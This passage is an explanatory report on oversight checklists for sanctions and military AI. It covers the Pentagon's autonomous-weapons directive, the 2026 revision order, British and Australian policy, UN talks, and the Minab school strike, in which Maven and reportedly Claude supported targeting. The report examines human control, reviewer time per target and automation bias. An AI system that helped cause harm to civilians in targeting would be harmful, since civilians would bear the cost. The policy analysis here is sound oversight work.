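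At the end of July, Roosevelt approved a plan to let Japan keep buying oil, up to mid-1930s levels. The committee never released the money. While Roosevelt was away for part of August, meeting Winston Churchill off Newfoundland, the freeze became an unannounced embargo. Vandenbroeck recounts that Japan offered to barter $60 million of silk for American goods, mainly oil, which would have avoided the need for dollars. Acheson and Vice President Henry Wallace rejected the offer in mid-September.

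The historians Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley blamed officials for turning a flexible freeze into a total one. The July plan supports their view, as does Interior Secretary Harold Ickes's record that Roosevelt preferred to slip a noose around Japan's neck and jerk it now and then. Waldo Heinrichs put more weight on Roosevelt's own strategy, arguing that the president had reason to want a full embargo because it might keep Japan from joining Germany's attack on the Soviet Union. The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations, since officials probably went beyond their instructions in August, but Roosevelt learned of the result by early September and left it in place. By then, relaxing the freeze could have looked like weakness.

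Japan's leaders had little reason to care who had decided. According to JACAR, a Japanese government archive, the army increasingly feared that the country would run out of resources, and on 12 September the war minister told students to economise because of the oil embargo. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) notes that Japan had enough fuel for 18 to 24 months, or less if it fought on a larger scale. Each month of negotiation used up fuel that Japan would need for a war, which strengthened the case for attacking soon.

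The war had other causes besides the embargo. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in early July 1941 its leaders had already agreed to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Milder sanctions might have delayed the attack on Pearl Harbor without preventing it, but Roosevelt would still have had something to offer Japan and harsher measures to threaten.

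### Questions for a sanctions proposal

The questions below also cover retaliation by force and sanctions that become stricter than leaders approved, both of which the Treasury's framework leaves out. A leader who has already decided can ignore the answers, as with a checklist for the use of force. Officials should therefore answer the questions before anyone announces the sanctions, while the measure is still easy to change.

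| Question | Answer that should change the design |
|---|---|
| What must the target do for the sanctions to end, and has anyone told it? | Nobody can say, or the demand amounts to giving up power. Narrow the demand, or treat the measure as a constraint and stop expecting concessions. |
| Who can lift the sanctions, and would they? | Relief needs a vote that the government would probably lose. Get the power to suspend the sanctions first, or do not offer relief in negotiations. |
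| What result would show that they are working, and by when? | There is no figure or date. Set both, and let the measure expire unless senior officials renew it with reasons. |
| What could the target do besides give in? | It could seize by force what it can no longer buy, and its stocks are running down. Leave it a limited supply, and have the head of government approve any further cut. |
| Who could replace the lost trade? | Other countries can do so within months. Bring them in first, or choose goods that only the coalition supplies. |
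| How will civilians pay for food, medicine and aid? | The law allows it but no bank has agreed to handle the payments. Issue licences on the first day and arrange a payment channel before announcing the sanctions. |
| Who decides on exceptions, and how would leaders learn that the sanctions had become too strict? | Officials can block every exception without telling anyone. Put the permitted amounts in writing, and report refusals to the leader each month. |

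## What must be shown before a military AI system is deployed?

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Officials who approve one, unlike those who impose sanctions, cannot know in advance what it will target, or when and where it will attack. The United States has the most detailed public rules for this decision. They require three senior Pentagon officials to approve such weapons twice, with some exceptions. But the rules set few measurable standards, and software that only recommends targets to a person does not need this approval. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the rules within 90 days, and no new version appears to be public.

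### Does the weapon need senior approval?

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", ban autonomous weapons, or require a person to approve each shot.

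A flowchart in the directive helps a programme work out whether its weapon needs senior approval. It amounts to four questions:

1. **Is it a weapon system that the directive covers?** Unarmed vehicles, mines and cyber tools fall outside it.
2. **Can it select and engage targets by itself?** If an operator always selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval.
3. **Is it one of the exempt kinds?** These are mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment are also exempt.
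4. **Has an earlier approval already covered it?** A new approval is necessary if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially.

Whether the directive classes a weapon as autonomous depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. An operator who sends a missile after six particular tanks on a road is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the missile steers itself for the last few miles. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive does not treat a model of tank as a specific target group.

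Defensive systems are exempt because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, but they can still do harm. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, hit an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and the crew had to eject.

Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules, and the directive calls for a written record of why each one is exempt. A programme can ask a working group of officials whether it needs senior approval, but the group advises only when asked, so a programme that misclassifies its own weapon might never reach the people who could object. The cyber directive of 2012 had a similar weakness, because the department that wanted to run an operation judged whether it was serious enough to go to the president.

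### What must the officials verify?

A weapon that needs senior approval must get it before formal development and again before operational use. Three officials must approve it each time. Two of them are always the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before operational use.

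Before development, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it, and before fielding they examine what the programme has demonstrated. The table lists the requirements for fielding as questions and shows which answers would clearly fail.

| Question before fielding | Answer that would clearly fail |
|---|---|
| Has the programme shown that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force? | None stated, because "appropriate" has no definition |
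| Are protections against failure, tampering and hacking in place, and is someone watching for changes in how and where the weapon operates? | There is no monitoring |
| Have tests covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures? | There were no such tests, but the directive sets no maximum error rate |
| Can engineers reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour? | Nobody has demonstrated it, but there is no time limit |
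| Do operators and commanders have training that explains the weapon's limits, and do they use it? | There is no training |
| Can trained operators understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions off? | There is no clear procedure for switching them off |
| Will the use of AI be consistent with the department's ethical principles? | None stated |
| Have lawyers completed a legal review? | The review is unfinished |

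The directive requires a go/no-go decision, but most of the questions behind it are open-ended. An official can easily reject a weapon that has no training course or legal review, but it is harder to reject one for making too many mistakes, because the directive doesn't set a limit. It defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't set any itself.

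Realistic test conditions matter because the same weapon can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Suppose a weapon recognises 98 percent of tanks and mistakes 2 percent of trucks for tanks. In a trial with 20 tanks and 20 trucks, it would probably attack nearly all the tanks and at most one truck. In a valley with 20 tanks and 1,000 trucks, it would mistake about 20 trucks for tanks, so about half its targets would be trucks.

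Testing for rare mistakes also takes many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon chooses a wrong target less than 1 percent of the time, a programme needs about 300 independent trials without an error, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. For a limit of 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000. A major software update could require repeating many of them. The directive requires further testing after such changes, using automated tools and simulation whenever feasible, but a simulation can only include countermeasures its designers thought of.

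Two questions from the review before development have no direct counterpart in the review before fielding. The first is whether the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second is whether the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or seek the operator's input. The directive's general policy still requires tests of the time and area limits, but the officials who give final approval should consider both questions again because they will then have test results to answer them with.

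Neither list has a question about how a rival might perceive the weapon. An autonomous submarine that follows another country's nuclear missile submarines could pass every item and still convince that country it was about to lose its deterrent.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause sets no expiry date and requires no review afterwards. But it covers only the senior approvals, so the separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply.

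### Software that recommends targets

Much of the AI that armed forces now use doesn't fire weapons. Decision-support systems, for example, recommend targets, priorities or courses of action to a person who formally decides. Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, finds and identifies objects in images and video. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, cites Maven as one of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February.

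The directive does not require senior review for software of this kind. It applies only to software that is part of a weapon system, and such software will usually count as semi-autonomous, because the definition includes systems that cue possible targets to an operator and rank the ones selected, as long as the operator keeps control of the choice.

This makes sense if the operator really chooses. But a person who approves a recommendation every few seconds, without time to check it, may have no more influence on the result than someone supervising an autonomous weapon, yet the directive would treat the two cases very differently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions, which seems right at least for the boundary between these two cases.

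Outsiders also can't tell how strict the senior review has been or how many weapons, if any, it has rejected. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. Three months after that deadline, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

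The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision might contain. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It criticises foreign competitors for having little regard for human oversight. Its own policy section holds commanders accountable for lawful use but never mentions human judgment.

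It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement is useful but differs from judgment over the use of force, because correcting a weapon after it has hit the wrong building doesn't protect the people inside.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing the human from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Such a list makes a very clear checklist, because a project that matches any item is stopped. The new memorandum has no comparable list for weapons.

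A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the revision (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, whether carried out by autonomous weapons or prompted by recommendations from decision-support software. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. His other questions included whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory and who was responsible for limiting harm to civilians.

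The question about deliberately triggered accidents is a good addition because the directive calls for tests against enemy countermeasures but doesn't cover how an accident would affect an alliance. Senator Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. His letter can put pressure on the Pentagon, but no answer to it would stop a weapon from being deployed.

Congress could do more by writing requirements into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the directive's review process into law and spell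 out what its phrase about human judgment requires. A system would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it and to intervene or end an attack;
- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

For most of these questions, it is clear which answer means the system fails. An inspector can check whether a weapon records why it chose a target, but not whether a level of judgment is "appropriate". However, a weapon can pass a check for an abort button even if nobody would have time to press it.

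The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and it would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Because this is a committee draft, its clauses will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers keep them in the final act.

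### Britain, Australia and legal reviews

British policy spreads the decision over a project's life instead of concentrating it in two senior reviews. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, covers AI across defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. It therefore covers target-recommending software, which can avoid the American review. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess ethical risks, record how they are dealing with them and refer serious ones upwards, but how far up a risk goes depends partly on how serious the team thinks it is.

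Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons. Its 2022 policy on defence AI explained that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system in advance. A commander could therefore meet the requirement by restricting a weapon to one stretch of sea for two hours, without watching what it attacks.

Australia, which issued a defence AI policy in March 2026, took a similar approach in a 2019 paper for the United Nations weapons talks. The paper described a "system of control" with nine stages, running from the legal framework and design through testing, training and limits on use to an evaluation afterwards. The stages reflect how people exercise judgment at many points before a weapon fires, but dividing control this way also makes it harder to identify the one person who should have refused.

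Britain and Australia must also carry out legal reviews under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires similar reviews under its own rules.

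A weapon fails legal review outright if nobody can direct it at a military target or if it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, because such weapons are unlawful everywhere. The legality of most autonomous weapons would depend on where forces use them. A weapon that mistakes 2 percent of trucks for tanks, for example, might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful on a busy road. A careful reviewer would approve it only for certain surroundings, and a unit that moved it elsewhere would need a new review.

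The law does not set an acceptable error rate, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. States review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to carry out such reviews regularly.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Recent drafts by their experts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines two positions. The United States has preferred the term judgment, which people can exercise when they plan an attack, while many other governments want control, which suggests that someone can still affect the weapon after launch.

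The drafts make the phrase more concrete by listing ways to achieve it, such as limiting the types of target, the length of an operation, and the area and scale of attacks. Officials could quite easily make these limits conditions for approval. For example, they could refuse to approve a weapon if nobody can state the maximum area it may search, or if it could keep searching after the commander's information is out of date.

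International talks on autonomous weapons have so far given planners some useful wording but no new obligation. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

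### Question lists for AI projects

Directives and laws say what officials must establish. Separate question lists help the engineers and managers who build AI systems to get there. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published guidelines with worksheets in 2021. Before a project starts, they ask whether the team has:

- defined the task, a way to measure performance and a baseline to compare it with;
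- checked where the data comes from and who owns it;
- identified the users and the person responsible for the mission;
- considered who could be harmed, how badly and how likely that is;
- planned how to detect errors and return to the old system.

Later questions cover manipulation of the data, responsibility for monitoring, and outside audits.

The question about a baseline is the most useful. If the new software identifies 85 percent of vehicles correctly and experienced analysts identify 90 percent, the team has a reason to stop. Without a baseline, 85 percent might look impressive. The question about harm is less useful, because a team can list several serious harms and still continue. Bryce Goodman, who helped write the guidelines, said in 2021 that there has to be an option to say that the technology isn't ready or that the problem doesn't suit AI. The worksheets let a manager make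 that choice but don't specify which answers require it.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit is broader. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO introduces toolkit for AI ethical compliance* (2023) reports that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office based it partly on the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets. Teams write down their concerns about a project, decide how to measure them, try to improve the results, and keep records and monitor the system once it is in use. The method is sensible because it turns a vague worry about bias into a test that someone can run. But the toolkit is voluntary, and teams set their own standards for passing.

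In 2024 the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, proposed that nuclear-armed states assess for themselves how AI and other new technologies could affect their nuclear decisions, and what limits they should set. Governments are unlikely to let outsiders inspect their nuclear command systems, so a self-assessment may be the most they will accept. But it is also the easiest kind of checklist to complete without changing anything, because the same government chooses the standard, gives the answer and keeps it secret.

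Self-assessment can still include clear limits. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a similar principle in 2024. These statements cover the decision to launch, so an early-warning system that uses AI could comply with them and still give a president a false warning of incoming missiles. Assessors should therefore identify what other source would confirm a warning before it reached the president, and fail any system that has none.

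An open question often becomes a gate if someone adds a number, a demonstration or a name.

| Question that invites description | Version with a failing answer |
|---|---|
| How will the team respond if the system makes errors? | Has the unit switched it off and returned to the old method within ten minutes? |
| How well does it perform? | Does it make fewer errors than the current method in the places where the unit will use it? |
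| What harms could it cause? | Which harm would end the project, and who has agreed in writing to end it? |
| How will people oversee it? | How many recommendations an hour can one reviewer check, and does the system stop at that number? |

The right limits will differ between systems. The team should set them before testing starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose limits the system has already met.

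There is little public evidence that the Pentagon's lists have changed many projects. Officials told GAO that weapons and other projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, or one person for every 126 uses of AI. The armed services and agencies do most of the work themselves, so the office was never meant to check every project, but three people can't do much to help them or notice which projects skip it. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staffing problem and define roles in the forum where its organisations are meant to resolve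 such issues.

### The case for faster fielding

Delay can also kill people. Suppose 10 attack drones a month fly at a base whose defences stop 5 of them, and a new AI system would stop 8. Each month of review lets 3 more drones through, or 18 over six months. If the review would only reduce a very small risk of hitting a friendly aircraft, the base may be safer with the system now. A checklist that covers the dangers of a new weapon, but not the dangers of continuing without it, will be biased towards delay.

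Software also becomes outdated quickly in war. An enemy who learns how a drone finds its targets can change camouflage or jam its signals within weeks, so a version that took a year to approve may no longer work. Jamming is also an argument for autonomy, since a drone that has lost contact with its pilot can't receive permission.

The Pentagon is acting on these arguments. Its January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first and calls for models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military use. A November memo is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department also plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

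These are good reasons to shorten purchasing and testing, but weaker reasons to drop the senior review in the 2023 directive. The directive already exempts a supervised system that shoots down drones over a base, and a drone that loses its signal and homes in on a tank its pilot had chosen. The review mainly covers weapons that choose their own targets when attacking or that may target people, and mistakes with those weapons are the hardest to justify by urgency. The deputy secretary can already waive the review in an emergency.

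Careful testing can also save time. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI argued that troops adopt a system sooner if they trust it. This is plausible, since soldiers who have seen a system fail may leave it switched off. However, commanders under attack may accept a system long before anyone has shown that it is trustworthy.

Officials can field a weapon early by approving it for a narrow use and extending the approval as evidence accumulates. They might first approve a drone only for attacks on armoured vehicles, in an area without civilians and on flights of less than 30 minutes. The results would help them decide whether to allow it near a town. The 2023 directive would fit this approach, because it requires a new approval when targets or surroundings change substantially. It is unclear whether a new approval would take weeks or years, because the Pentagon has not published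 how long its reviews last.

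## What does the Minab school strike show about checks on AI-supported targeting?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using Maven, software that helps people find and rank targets. Planned American strikes go through several checks that should remove a school from a target list. The best-supported explanation is that these checks relied on a record that was years out of date, and that commanders went ahead despite warnings about its age. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and AI's role is still unclear.

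### The checks before a planned strike

Military staff build lists of fixed targets long before a war, and each target should pass five checks before a commander approves a strike.

| Check | Question | Who can stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Is the intelligence about the target accurate? | Intelligence agencies can withhold approval |
| Validation | Does striking it serve the commander's aims, and do the law of war and the rules of engagement allow it? | The commander, or staff acting for the commander |
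| No-strike list | Is it a protected place, such as a school or hospital? | A listed place is off limits unless senior officers change its status |
| Collateral damage estimation | Whom or what else could the weapon harm? | A high estimate sends the decision to a more senior commander, who can refuse |
| Legal advice | Would the attack be lawful? | The lawyer advises, but the commander decides |

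Collateral damage estimation is a short checklist, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) built on five basic questions. In outline, planners check whether anyone has positively identified the target, whether civilians or protected places are within the weapon's reach, and whether another weapon or method would spare them. If a clinic stands 60 metres from an arms store, for example, planners might choose a smaller bomb or attack at night when the clinic is empty. If no alternative would avoid the harm, they estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure, then decide whether that harm is excessive for the military gain and whether a more senior commander must make the decision.

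The manual on developing targets adds open questions, including how the adversary would react to losing the target. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the manual also calls for a target's file to have "minimally populated" entries on collateral damage before vetting. A file could meet that standard even if no one had recently checked for civilians.

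If five independent checks each caught 90 percent of wrong targets, only 1 wrong target in 100,000 would get through. But if everyone relies on the same database record, and it lists a school as a naval building, all five checks can fail together. The vetting looks sound, the no-strike list has no entry for the school, the damage estimate includes no children, and the lawyer sees a lawful military target.

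### What is known about Minab

The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Iranian state media reported that the dead were 73 boys, 47 girls and 35 adults, 26 of them teachers (Al-Monitor, 2026). Other Iranian counts exceed 175.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has come closest to an official admission. In May he told a House committee that his staff had reviewed 39 reported strikes on Iranian schools and health facilities, and that only Minab "correlated with a U.S. strike", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026) reports that he also said the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. Iran's foreign ministry called this a "baseless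 fabrication".

Even if Cooper is right about the base, that would not explain the strike. A school inside a military compound is still protected unless someone is using it for military purposes, and planners attacking the rest of the compound would have to count the children in their damage estimate.

Anonymous officials have told reporters more. In March a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. In July, 25 senators summarised later press reports in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to those reports, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but did so in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Others reportedly reviewed the site several more times without correcting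 the database.

The most serious allegation is that commanders knew the data was old. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior officers received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources told CNN that the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*).

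The two companies whose software drew the most attention have said little that outsiders can check. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Claude, Anthropic's model, reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If Anthropic does not know, its assurance that a human makes the final decision describes the rules and is not evidence about this strike.

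The Pentagon's investigator, a general from outside Central Command, reportedly submitted findings in April. In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the findings, according to *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (ABC News, 2026). The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public therefore does not know who last reviewed the target, what images they saw, or what Maven displayed.

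Cohen's sources said leaders never ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment after the strike, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but another official said the independent investigation replaced it. Either way, officers still choosing targets in Iran may have gone months without learning why this one was wrong.

### What Maven did on the first day

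The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can suggest targets and rank ways of attacking them, while language models such as Claude summarise documents. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days and the tempo at more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war.

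Accounts of Maven's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab compound had probably been on a human-made list for years. Both accounts can be true, because software can prioritize a target that people had already identified. In that case, AI may have contributed to the strike by raising the compound's priority, though it did not mistake the school for a base.

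After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets.

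These changes address the reported fault directly, but nobody has published evidence of how many errors they catch. Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence databases, so an analyst who sees a warning has to get someone else to fix the record. Otherwise, what happened with the 2019 note could happen again.

### How much time was there for each target?

Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers normally look at planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Pentagon has not said how many people did this for Iran, but it is possible to work out what different numbers would allow. The table assumes that:

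- one person checks each target once;
- each reviewer works ten hours a day and does nothing else;
- every target gets the same amount of time.

The time per target is the reviewers' total working minutes divided by the number of targets. Ten reviewers working 600 minutes each have 6,000 minutes, or six minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The last column uses 5,000 targets a day, which Maven has since made possible, according to a book on the programme that Kane and Chaudhry cite.

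| Reviewers | 1,000 targets in one day | 1,000 targets over two days | 5,000 targets in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 minute 12 seconds |
| 50 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 200 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 24 minutes |

Six minutes might be enough to confirm that coordinates match a photograph, but probably not to compare old and new satellite images, search Iranian websites and ask a specialist about anything odd. Requiring two people to check each target separately would halve every figure in the table.

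But reviewers could have checked the targets before the last day. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. Ten people working ten hours a day for 20 days could have spent two hours on each of 1,000 targets. They could also have started with the records that carried warnings. If 200 of the 1,000 did, ten reviewers could have spent half an hour on each in a single ten-hour day. The shortage of time on 28 February therefore seems to have been partly a choice.

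### Old data, ignored warnings, cut staff or reliance on AI?

Each of the four main explanations implies that a different check failed, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | Main evidence | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | The 2019 note that never reached the database | Vetting, and upkeep of the no-strike list |
| Ignored warnings | CNN's sources on "expediency" | Validation, and the commander's approval |
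| Cut staff | Reports of deep cuts to oversight and civilian-harm offices | The search for nearby civilians that supports the damage estimate |
| Reliance on AI | Officials' accounts of the unreleased review | The last human review before the strike |

The evidence is strongest for old data, which several news organisations reported separately. President Trump has also conceded that old intelligence may have been involved. Public information would have exposed the error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Albergotti.

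The reported warnings matter most for the design of a checklist. If CNN's sources are right, the system gave the correct warning, but the people in charge could dismiss it and proceed. A go/no-go gate could instead have blocked, for example, any target whose latest review was more than 30 days old until a named analyst had looked at a current image. This would have delayed some legitimate strikes on the first day, and commanders would have disliked that because surprise was valuable.

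There is less evidence about staffing. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reported in March that Hegseth had cut some Pentagon oversight offices by up to 90 percent. Those offices investigate and advise, and they may never have reviewed this target. Current and former members of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths. Their caution is credible because they had an interest in claiming that it would have.

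The role of AI is the most disputed point. Albergotti, writing in March before most of the details emerged, argues that people made the mistake and that AI could have caught it by comparing images. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites a September Bloomberg report that officials involved in the Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI, outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. The article's headline goes further than its reporting, which treats AI as one cause among several.

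A person reading the same outdated record without Maven could have approved the same strike. But without Maven, staff could hardly have prepared 1,000 strikes so quickly, and they might have had more time to notice the school. Reviewers may also have trusted a target more because it appeared in a polished system (automation bias), but no published evidence shows that they did. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

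The same kind of failure happened long before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that July that none of the databases used to check the target listed the embassy at its current address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups that attack with the Minab strike. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without that information.

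The Minab strike proves that a school anyone could find online can pass every American check, but one strike can't show how often this happens or whether AI has made it more common. Cooper told senators that it was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald. His account would imply an extremely low error rate, but investigations by human rights groups and journalists contradict it. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many schools the checks removed from the target list before the war.

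### Did stricter rules save civilians in earlier wars?

The clearest evidence comes from Afghanistan. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force there, issued a tactical directive that restricted air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops under fire from a house were to consider withdrawing instead of calling in an air strike, though they could still defend themselves if they had no other option.

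The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 552 civilians killed by air attacks in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. The US Air Force recorded roughly 5,000 weapons released in both 2008 and 2010, so less bombing does not explain the fall. Deaths per 100 weapons fell from about 11 to about 3, though these rates are approximate because the death and weapon counts do not cover exactly the same aircraft.

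The directive probably deserves only some of the credit. McChrystal's predecessor had already tightened the rules in 2008, and the number of foreign troops rose sharply, which changed how and where they fought. Some soldiers complained that the restrictions put them in danger. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found no sign that restraint had led to more American deaths.

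Civilian deaths in Afghanistan rose after the United States loosened its rules for air strikes, mainly because there were more strikes. In 2017 the Trump administration dropped a requirement that Afghan fighters be close to American or allied troops before aircraft could attack them. Neta Crawford of Brown University's Costs of War project calculated that international air strikes killed 330 percent more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. The number of weapons released rose even faster, from about 1,300 to about 7,400, so deaths per weapon fell. Checks on each target did not make up for the loss of the old rule, which had protected civilians mostly by preventing strikes.

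In 2018 the Pentagon also removed a standard cut-off for expected civilian deaths from its doctrine. Commanders had used it to decide when a more senior officer had to approve a strike. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" for discussing civilian casualties. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process was rigorous. If the database showed no school at Minab, a cut-off would not have sent the strike to a more senior officer, because the estimate of civilian deaths would have been close to zero.

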